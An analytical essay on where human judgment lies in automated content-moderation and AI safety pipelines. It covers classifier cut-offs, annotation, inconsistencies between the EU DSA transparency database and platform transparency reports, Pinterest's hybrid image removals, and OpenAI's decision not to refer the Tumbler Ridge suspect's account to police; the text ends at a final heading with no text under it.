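# Who makes the decisions in AI safety processes described as automated

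## Rules, cut-offs and judgment in an automated process

AI companies and online platforms use software for much of their safety work, such as searching posts for threats, testing new models for dangerous behavior and sorting product changes by risk. They often call this work automated, or say it has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before the software's output takes effect. An outsider can't tell from either description who made the choices that determined a particular outcome. Someone may have made them years earlier when drafting a rule or setting a cut-off that few people in the company know about.

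Most of these processes are pipelines, fixed series of steps that turn an input into a safety decision. Software does some of the steps and people do the others. In an invented example, a man who has just received a parking fine writes on a social network, "I'm going to burn that parking office down." A classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category, gives the post 0.86 out of 1 as a possible threat. The company has set two cut-offs, at 0.80 and 0.95. The software immediately deletes posts that score above 0.95, queues those between the cut-offs for human review, and leaves up those below 0.80. The man's post goes to a reviewer, who removes it. He appeals, and a second reviewer upholds the removal.

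### Six kinds of decision point

A decision point is a step where a different reasonable choice would change what happens to a case or a model. The parking post went through six kinds of decision point.

1. Writing the rule: the policy bans threats against people and property. A policy that covered only people would have allowed the post.
2. Labeling examples: annotators, who mark sample posts so that the classifier can learn from them, had marked angry exaggeration as threatening. With the opposite labels the score might have been 0.40.
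3. Setting the cut-off: if human review had started at 0.90, nobody would have read the post.
4. Choosing which cases people see: the queue puts the most widely viewed posts first. In a queue sorted by date this one might have waited for weeks.
5. Deciding the single case: another reviewer might have taken the post for a bad joke.
6. Granting exceptions or appeals: the second reviewer could have restored it because the man had never threatened anyone before.

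Only the last two involve anybody who read the post. People had settled the other four before the man wrote a word.

### Discretion, error and mere presence

Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes that the written rules leave open. The idea comes from the study of public officials. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis held that officials have discretion when the limits that actually bind them allow more than one course of action, including doing nothing. Leaving a post up, or never opening it, can therefore be an exercise of discretion as much as deleting it. Davis wrote about officials whose powers come from law, whereas a company writes most of its own limits and can rewrite them. The executives who control a policy therefore have more discretion than the reviewers who apply it.

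A person can take part in a decision without having any discretion. In Hudson Properties v. Governing Board (1984), the California Court of Appeal distinguished discretionary acts, in which an official uses his own judgment, from ministerial acts, which he must perform in a prescribed way once certain facts exist, whatever he thinks of the result. The case is excerpted in *What is considered discretion when it comes to discretion?*, a page from the legal research company Alexi. A reviewer who has to delete every post containing a listed phrase does ministerial work, even if the company's records name that reviewer as the one who decided.

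Discretion also differs from error, though the two are easily confused in labeling. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models mark chatbot replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two of the models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the replies. The researchers expect people to disagree more than that and, extrapolating from the models, estimate that a new set of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the dataset they used. They also studied human ratings directly, using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misread the instructions and marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.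 The instructions were unclear on this point, so the raters had to use their own judgment.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call annotators' latitude in choosing between answers "alignment discretion" and propose ways to measure it. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that they are tired and have trouble concentrating. An annotator who cares most about reducing anxiety will prefer a soothing answer, while one who cares most about referring people to experts will prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor. A model trained on their preferences learns how they rank these priorities, even if nobody wrote the ranking down.

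Setting the cut-off requires a value judgment, as labeling does, even though it looks more technical. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, no human reviews the posts, and the company thinks a missed threat is *m* times as bad as a wrongful removal. Removing a post then does less expected harm than leaving it up if the probability that it is a threat is greater than 1/(1 + *m*). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off should be 0.5. A cut-off of 0.95 makes sense only if the company considers one wrongful removal as bad as nineteen missed threats. Better data can make the scores more accurate, but someone still has to judge how bad one error is relative to the other.

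When Meta changed its filters in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called the change "a tradeoff" that would mean catching "less bad stuff" in exchange for fewer mistaken removals. The software went on scoring and deleting posts, but an executive had decided which kind of mistake it should make more often.

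The outcome of a single case can also depend on who reviews it. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) describes a Facebook post with that image and a caption accusing Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. Meta first reviewed the post and left it up. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review contested moderation decisions, then raised the case. Meta reviewed the post again, found that it broke the company's hateful conduct policy and removed it.

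### How computers moved discretion to designers

Public administration went through a similar change decades before AI companies did. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it in two Dutch services, student grants and traffic fines. The officials who once awarded grants knew many of the students and had wide discretion in their decisions. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

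The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardize the steps before it. Printed decisions needed fixed categories, and those categories needed fixed criteria, which told the agency in advance which facts it needed to collect. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

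Speeding fines changed faster. A police officer used to be able to let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. Under the system that began in 1990, cameras photograph license plates and a computer sends out fixed fines. Drivers can still appeal, but a prosecutor can no longer reduce the fine when a driver shows that a traffic sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion in these services moved to the people who designed the systems. The designers had to turn the law into decision trees, which meant choosing definitions for vague terms and deciding which databases to connect. The grant software, for instance, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread the same rules would have affected only his own cases.

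The change had advantages. An official might be influenced by seeing who came by car, which software avoids. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions were legally sounder when computers fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research arose where the software covered only part of a case and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under detailed law, and leave open whether it applies to work such as teaching or nursing. Rules that list interests to be weighed are harder to turn into software than rules of the form "if this, then that". Many safety rules require such weighing, including any rule about what counts as a threat. Training a classifier on examples avoids this difficulty, but gives annotators some of the discretion that Bovens and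 Zouridis found among programmers.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes a later study of Dutch agencies by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff had kept some freedom and that the computer system concealed it. An official who can no longer change a decision may still influence it by how he enters the facts. The chapter also describes how the Dutch tax administration chooses which tax returns officials see. Computers decide about 90% of the 11 million returns that arrive each year, and preset fraud-risk rules select the rest for officials. Officials may use a good deal of judgment on those returns, but the people who wrote the risk rules decided which returns would get any human judgment.

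### Four functions that software can take over separately

Engineers and psychologists who study how people work with machines had already found the word "automated" too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. With the parking post, software gathered the text and analyzed it by giving it a score, a reviewer chose the action, and software then deleted the post. In the Dutch grant office of the early 1980s, the computer chose the action, and the official only pressed a button to put it into effect. A company could describe either process as having a human in the loop.

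The automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a colleague that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. That is a serious problem for predicting how well a control room will perform, but it matters less for recording which tasks the software took over. For that purpose, the bigger gap is that the four functions describe a system in operation and leave out the rule, the labels and the cut-off, which people settled before the first case arrived.

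### Two ways to misdescribe a process

People can call a process automated even when its results depend on human choices. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a move to "AI-first enforcement" in which staff still write the policies, train the models and measure their performance. Staff also make the final decision when users appeal against losing an account, and handle the reports to police that the law requires. Other accounts of the change leave out much of this work. The title of OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) suggests a complete replacement, but the entry itself reports that AI has replaced some human moderation. Even replacing all the moderators would remove people from only some of the six kinds of decision point.

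The opposite mistake is to credit a person with a decision when that person had nothing to decide. The grant officials are the clearest case. A reviewer today may be in the same position because the rules dictate the answer, because the screen shows a score without the material behind it, or because the reviewer lacks time or has no authority to say no. Courts have had to rule on how much a person must contribute before a decision stops counting as automated. That contribution can be hard to establish. Bovens and Zouridis do not give an override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which a person departs from the system's recommendation, and a low rate could have meant either that the computer was good or that the officials were passive.

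One process can be misdescribed in both ways. Anyone who blamed the computer or the official for a refused grant in 1982 overlooked the designers.

This affects accountability. If the network tells the man with the parking fine that an algorithm removed his post, he has nobody to question. If it names the reviewer, he will complain to someone who may only have applied a policy that other people wrote. Bovens and Zouridis asked who the designers of government systems answer to, and proposed that agencies publish their decision trees and parliaments review them. A private company has no parliament overseeing it, so the people who set its cut-offs answer to its management unless a law or a contract requires otherwise.

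Correcting errors depends on the same knowledge. A reviewer's mistake affects one post, but a badly chosen cut-off affects every post that scores near it. The OECD entry notes the Oversight Board's concern about systematic errors in millions of decisions. The Board had earlier warned that the company's software for removing images could make problems worse, according to Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*. The remedy has to fit where the error arose. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training for annotators who misread their task and clearer wording where the policy is vague. They say that where annotators hold different values, the developer has to deliberate about whose view should count, a step that the usual majority vote skips. Appeals will not find every error. The man whose post was removed has a reason to appeal, but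 a real threat that scored 0.79 stays up without review unless another user reports it.

Outsiders also need to know where in the process people make choices before they can judge a safety claim. Meta reports that in early tests its AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Both figures depend on what the company counted as a violation. Meta says that before deployment it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so at least part of the testing measures agreement with employees who could themselves be mistaken. It also says that every model must reach "specific accuracy benchmarks", but the announcement gives no figures for them, so readers cannot tell how many wrongful removals or missed violations Meta was willing to accept.

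## Content removals in the EU: what platforms' records say about who decided

In the European Union, the social network that deleted the parking post would have to tell the man why and whether software played a part in the decision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, also requires platforms to file a copy of each explanation in a public database and publish regular reports on their moderation. These records give outsiders more data on automated moderation than they have ever had. For the largest social networks, however, the database and the reports often conflict on whether a person took part.

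### Two records of the same removals

When a platform removes a user's content or restricts access to it, Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it and the facts the platform relied on. Under Article 24(5), the platform must also send every statement, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone can search and download the statements, but the database does not contain the removed content. A reader who sees that a platform removed a post as a threat therefore cannot check whether it was one.

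In September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and reported that 43% of decisions were fully automated. The platforms include online shops and app stores, so the figure is a poor estimate of the share on social networks.

The second record is the transparency report, which platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU publish twice a year. Each report gives aggregate figures for the whole period: how many restrictions the platform imposed, how accurate its automated tools were, how many moderators it had for each language and how many users complained. Platforms chose their own formats until July 2025, when standard templates became mandatory. The first reports using them cover the second half of 2025.

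The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes two required fields in the database that concern automation. One records whether the platform detected the content by automated means, yes or no. The other records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The schema does not define these three values but refers platforms to a separate page of explanations. One of its sample error messages still gives "Yes" and "No" as the only accepted values for the decision field.

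The parking post could be recorded in more than one way. Software found it, so the entry for automated detection would be "yes". In the decision field, an employee who considers only the reviewer's choice would enter "not automated", while one who considers the whole pipeline would enter "partially automated". If the post had scored 0.97, the entry would be "fully automated", even though people had set the cut-off. Neither field records who set a cut-off, labeled the training examples or wrote the rule.

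### Contradictions in the second half of 2025

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested the new system by comparing eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with all 630 million statements they filed in those six months. The platforms were Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, and all eight had substantial inconsistencies between the two records.

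Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation, but Meta marked none of the two networks' 237 million statements as fully automated. Meta apparently labels as partially automated many removals that its reports count as solely automated, which seems to explain most of the discrepancy. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially and fully automated decisions together, the difference between Facebook's reports and its statements became fairly small, though Instagram's stayed larger.

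X marked nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements as not automated. It also dated practically all of those decisions to the day the content appeared, and Trujillo and colleagues consider such speed implausible without software. According to the statements, almost all the content was synthetic media (artificially generated or altered material) and only a few dozen items were text, although X is mainly a network for short written posts. X's transparency report lists 20.9 million actions that the company took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains no statements for any of them.

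Pinterest recorded human detection and a partially automated decision in 99% of its 169 million statements. In its report, however, it gave very high levels of solely automated action. The statements and the report differed more on automation for Pinterest than for any of the other seven platforms. Pinterest also acted on unusually old content, with a median of 372 days between a user's post and the decision.

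Other platforms left most of their removals out of the database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but filed only about 170,000 statements for them. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and filed 690,000. YouTube's records on advertisements are more informative because the two totals almost agree, at 48 and 49 million, yet the share of automated actions differs greatly between them. The difference is 1.5 on Cohen's *h*, a scale for comparing proportions, which is as large as the gap between 100% and 54%. YouTube evidently included about the same number of events in both totals but described them differently.

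The records are also inconsistent about who started a case. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million statements to notices of illegal content from users and others, but its report counts 2,961 such actions. A problem can also seem to disappear when a platform changes how it fills in a form. According to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study from the Danish government center Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Snapchat used to count about 50,000 notices a month about sexual exploitation and abuse of minors, but the count was about 100 after it adopted a new way of reporting.

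Several of these contradictions have existed since the database opened. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined 353 million statements from the first 100 days, starting in September 2023, and found X the least consistent of the same eight platforms. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million early statements from a wider group of platforms that included shops and app stores. Even then, X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of solely automated moderation, which their statements contradicted. The 2025 standard templates did not change this.

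### Why 98.9% accuracy can mean missing almost everything

The new reports must also give three measures of how well automated moderation works. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software classified correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software flagged. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them. The last column is calculated from those three.

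| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
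| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

YouTube's software had an accuracy of 98.9% on users' content and a recall of 0.0015, meaning it found 15 of every 10,000 violations. Both figures are possible because violations are rare. Among a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would correctly flag 16 of them, miss the rest and wrongly flag about 3 harmless items. It would still be right about the 989,000 harmless items it left alone, so software that never flagged anything would also have scored 98.9%.

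The 10,800 comes from YouTube's own figures. Let *v* be the share of items that break the rules, *A* the accuracy, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. The software misses a share *v*(1 − *R*) of all items and wrongly flags a share *vR*(1/*P* − 1). These errors together must equal 1 − *A*, so

*v* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

For YouTube this gives 1.1%. The result is approximate because YouTube reported ranges for some of its automation figures, and it assumes that all three measures cover the same items.

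Applying the formula to the other platforms shows that they can't have been measuring the same thing. TikTok's figures fit a set in which about 96% of the items broke the rules. That share is implausibly high for TikTok's videos in general, so the company probably tested its software on content it had already singled out as suspicious. Violations that nobody noticed don't lower the software's measured recall in such a set. YouTube appears to have used something closer to all uploads. TikTok's recall of 94% is therefore no evidence that its software finds more violations than YouTube's. Snapchat's three figures can't describe any single set of items, perhaps because they are averages over different groups.

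Someone at each company chose what to test the software on, and that choice affects the published figures at least as much as the software's quality does. The legally required breakdown by language would help little. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content.

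Facebook's software is nearly always right when it flags something, but it misses 48% of violations. A high cut-off for flagging produces this pattern, which fits the change to Meta's filters that Zuckerberg announced in 2025, though the miss rate alone can't prove that the change caused it. But the Danish center cites a finding by the organization Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 as a result of the policy changes it announced that January. A decision of that kind shows up in the database only as a drop in the number of statements Meta files.

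### One judgment, a million removals

How Pinterest removes images helps explain its contradictory entries. Users save the same picture repeatedly, so one image can appear in many thousands of posts, called Pins. Pinterest distinguishes three kinds of removal. In a manual removal, a person reviews a Pin and takes it down. In an automated removal, software removes content based on a model's score. In a hybrid removal, a person decides that one Pin breaks the rules, and software then removes other Pins with a matching image.

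Between late September and the end of December 2023, Pinterest removed 12,440,132 of its EU users' Pins for adult content by the hybrid method, 10,912 manually and 57 automatically (Pinterest, 2024). The company could reasonably call the hybrid removals partially automated, because a person had judged each image, or solely automated, because nobody had looked at the copies. In late 2025 Pinterest seems to have called them partially automated in the database and solely automated in its report. The median age of 372 days also fits this explanation, since a new judgment about an image can lead to the removal of copies that users saved years earlier.

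With this method, a few mistakes can cause many wrongful removals. Pinterest's *Our H1 2021 transparency report* (2021), published in November 2021, discloses one such case. In the second quarter of that year, Pinterest removed 7,238 different images under its policy against harassment and criticism. They accounted for 1,238,782 Pins, about ten times as many as it removed in the previous quarter. A "small handful" of the images did not break the policy, and software had removed more than 990,000 Pins that matched them. Pinterest restored these Pins when it noticed the mistake.

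Pinterest was wrong about four of every five Pins that quarter. Measured by image, its error rate was below one in a thousand, if "a small handful" means five.

In terms of discretion, this was a handful of human decisions. The software only compared images, so calling this a million automated decisions wrongly suggests that it assessed each Pin. The people involved had made more than one choice about each image. Pinterest says that spreading a removal to copies may be wrong if the same image would be acceptable elsewhere, or if the first Pin broke the rules for another reason, such as an insulting caption. Someone had to decide both that the image was at fault and that its copies should go. Pinterest did not say which of these judgments failed in 2021. Engineers had also decided how similar two images must be to count as a match.

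Users had nearly a million Pins removed, each without any look at the context. Someone who had saved an insulting picture to criticize it would have lost it too. Readers therefore need both the number of images and the number of Pins, which Pinterest's global reports give side by side. The EU database counts restrictions, so its 169 million statements from Pinterest don't show how many judgments people made. A few images can account for most of a total even when nobody has made a mistake. When removals for adult sexual services jumped in early 2022, Pinterest explained that a handful of images made up almost two-thirds of them, according to Social Media Today.

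Pinterest's error figures also mix units. For late 2023, it reported later reversing 11% of its hybrid removals, counted by image, and under 1% of its automated removals, counted by Pin. An image in the 11% might represent two Pins or two hundred thousand. Pinterest treats the reversal rate as a possible error rate but notes that a reversal can itself be a mistake.

Pinterest reversed 47% of the account closures that its automated systems had made for child safety. The company explained that its policy is to close accounts first when children may be at risk and handle appeals afterwards, so the people who wrote the policy chose in advance to accept many wrongful closures.

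The person involved in a hybrid removal does not always work for the platform. Pinterest lets copyright owners upload an image and block it from the site, and software then removes any copies it finds. Pinterest classed all 524,425 of these removals in late 2023 as hybrid, since the copyright owner had decided what should be removed. In South Korea, government agencies sometimes send Pinterest digital fingerprints of illegal images, and software searches for matches. Pinterest classed the resulting 389 removals as automated, although officials had chosen the images and Pinterest's specialists reviewed the removals afterwards.

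Meta uses a similar method. It keeps banks of images that it has judged to break its rules, and software removes posts that match them. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a person with batons, which Meta had wrongly added to one of these banks. The software had removed a user's post of the cartoon sixteen months after the user shared it. Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 98% won. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank, causing further removals, until the case reached the Board. Meta's appeal results alone would not have shown that the original mistake remained. Pinterest had at least corrected its original decision.

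### Unclear form fields or misreporting

The contradictions between the records may have arisen because platforms interpreted the same fields differently, or because they filed information that is wrong under any interpretation.

Much of the evidence supports the first explanation. Pinterest's hybrid removals fit two of the three values for automated decisions, and most of Facebook's discrepancy disappears when the "partially" and "fully" categories are combined. YouTube's two totals for ads nearly match but its descriptions of them don't, as one would expect if two departments read "automated" differently. Companies also change their methods between publications. In its global report for the first half of 2023, Pinterest said that its DSA report used a different method because of regulatory guidance, and that it considered the global one more helpful. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission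 to define solely, partially and non-automated moderation more precisely, and want software to check each report against the template before publication.

This explanation does not work for X. No sensible definition of "not automated" covers 220,000 decisions that X made almost as soon as the content appeared, and no definition explains why 20.9 million actions have no statement. The system's newness does not explain the problems either, since researchers had already described them in X's earliest statements. Still, X may not have intended to deceive anyone. Trujillo and colleagues scored the quality of each platform's two records from 1 to 5. X received 1.00 for the database, the lowest score, and 4.67 for its report, tied for the highest. They suspect that separate teams produce the two records. A company trying to hide its use of software would be unlikely to describe it in a detailed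 public report. The uniform entries in the database look more like default values that nobody corrected, but they are still false, and a user who relied on one would believe that a person had judged the post.

Unclear fields probably explain most of what Pinterest and Meta filed, and carelessness or worse explains X's filings. The missing statements from YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn are harder to explain, because a platform may bundle several actions into one statement or may not have filed. Only the companies' internal logs could settle which happened. Cross-checking the public records can only help an auditor decide where to look.

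The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds and found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. These shares combine opinions on many obligations, so they can improve even if a platform's entries on automation stay wrong. The second round, for 2024–2025, also came too early to test the first reports on the standard templates.

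The platforms' own figures on moderation staff are uneven and sometimes impossible. X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without giving their languages or explaining what they do. Meta counted 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers for Facebook and Instagram together, but some of them work on content from outside the EU. The Danish center found that none of the eight platforms had moderators for all 24 official languages, and that TikTok had cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 since 2023. Meta also raised its figure for Danish speakers in late 2023 from 6 to 25 after the center had published a study using the lower figure.

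Meta listed one moderator for Maltese across Facebook and Instagram. One person can read only a small part of what Maltese speakers post there. Unless Meta translates posts for other reviewers, the people who set its rules and cut-offs have decided most Maltese cases before that moderator sees any of them.

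## OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account

The EU's records cover restrictions that platforms impose on users. They don't cover a company's decision not to tell the police about an alarming conversation it has read. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made such a decision in June 2025 about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged the account and the company had banned it, but people there had chosen not to report it.

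### From the flag to the shooting

Outsiders know about the decision from OpenAI's statements, from press reports that rely partly on unnamed sources, and from lawsuits whose allegations no court has tested. These accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but conflict over who refused to call the police.

*OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) made the internal debate public. Over several days in June 2025, the suspect, Van Rootselaar, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated review system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a possible sign of real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. The newspaper attributes its account of the employees' warnings to people familiar with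 the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered contacting the police, but said the account had not met its criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

OpenAI gave its most detailed explanation in a letter of February 26, 2026 from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. The company found a violation and banned the account, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff.

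Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "proactively reached out" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP confirmed to The Canadian Press (2026) that OpenAI did so after the shooting.

### What OpenAI had told its users

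On August 26, 2025, about two months after the ban, OpenAI described its monitoring in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in distress. When the company detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team could ban accounts or take other action. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement".

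OpenAI wrote that its reviewers can ban an account and judge the threat, but that an unidentified "we" refers cases to the police. A reader could easily conclude that the reviewers make that decision too. According to the Journal, leaders had made it in June, against the advice of some staff. OpenAI did not mention that leaders could be involved or explain what happens when employees disagree.

OpenAI also left out the word "credible", which its spokeswoman and O'Leary later said was part of the test. It did not say how high a conversation must score to reach a reviewer, or what it does when a banned user returns. These omissions do not make the description false, since the word "may" left OpenAI free not to report anyone. But OpenAI did not tell users who made the final decision, only that a human was involved.

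### Where the decisions lay

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), so the classifier's threshold did not keep the account from human reviewers. OpenAI has not published that threshold or said who chose it. O'Leary promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. This could help with conversations that the software misses, but it would not have changed what happened after this flag.

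Somebody then had to decide that the flagged posts deserved wider attention, since reviewers can't debate every conversation at length. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A dozen people discussed this account, which suggests that it stood out. Neither OpenAI nor the Journal has identified who escalated it or what rule, if any, required them to.

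The referral standard came next, and OpenAI has not published the version it used in June 2025. The company has described the standard inconsistently. The August post refers to an imminent "threat", the spokeswoman to a credible and imminent "risk", and O'Leary to credible and imminent "planning". A person can pose a serious risk without having planned anything, so a test that requires planning would exclude more cases. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him and work to define the standards for reporting cases to the police. That is the best public evidence of who wrote the standard, but Kwon was speaking in September 2026 and did not say who had approved the June 2025 version.

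Applying the standard to this account was a separate decision. If the written criteria required a user to name a target or a date, and Van Rootselaar had named neither, the leaders may have thought the rule gave them no choice, but they could still have made an exception or changed the rule. If the criteria said only "credible and imminent", somebody had to judge whether these conversations met that standard. Employees who knew of the same posts disagreed about what to do.

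It's also unclear whether the employees who wanted to call the police thought the account met OpenAI's standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) quotes them as seeing "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is close to the company's own test. The Journal reports a weaker view, that the writings indicated potential real-world violence. If The Next Web is right, the leaders rejected their staff's reading of the rule, but if the Journal is right, the employees may have wanted to report the account even though it fell short of the rule. The Journal's version is safer to rely on because the Journal broke the story and The Next Web credits it for the account of the debate.

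Other retellings attribute the decision to different people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, cites the Journal but writes that the dozen staff members themselves decided not to alert the authorities, leaving the leaders out of the decision.

Legal complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled it. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it to be true but does not know it directly.

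Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him, and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say who did decide or address the claim about Altman. He said that members of the investigations and legal teams know they "may have to make a decision" they will think about for the rest of their lives. That suggests the specialists decide, whereas the Journal reported that leaders did. Both could be true if the leaders were the heads of those teams, but OpenAI has not said so. The legal department's role is also unclear. Bond's report mentions it only in Kwon's reply, as a department that helps write and apply the standard, and the allegations she describes concern Lehane's team and Altman.

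OpenAI had separate software to detect banned users who returned, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company has not explained how the software matches accounts, why it failed, or whether the violence classifier flagged anything on the second account. The conversations may have scored below the classifier's cut-off, or a reviewer may have seen some of them without knowing that OpenAI had already banned the same person. A report to the police in June would not have depended on OpenAI recognizing her again.

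### The revised standard

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago" with help from specialists in mental health, behavior and law enforcement, and that such specialists now also helped assess difficult cases. The new criteria allow that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

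By OpenAI's account, the same conversations would lead to a different outcome under a different rule. The wording of the standard therefore helped determine the outcome, whoever applied it in June. The claim is weaker evidence than a real referral would be, because O'Leary made it after the shooting, when everyone knew what the user had done, and because the more flexible criteria leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them.

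The change came "several months" before late February, which could mean the autumn of 2025. In that case, OpenAI would have had a standard that covered Van Rootselaar's account before the shooting, but would not have applied it because the account was already closed. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked Altman in March to have OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

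OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on April 28, 2026, describes the review process more fully than the August 2025 post. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and pass a limited number on for deeper investigation, where they rate the risk using "structured criteria". The company now writes that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its earlier wording was "may refer". The document does not list the criteria or the people who can approve or refuse a referral.

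Users can appeal if OpenAI bans them, but nobody outside the company can appeal a decision not to report an account, because nobody outside knows about it. In June 2025, only the employees who disagreed with the decision could object.

### The case for a high bar, and the reply

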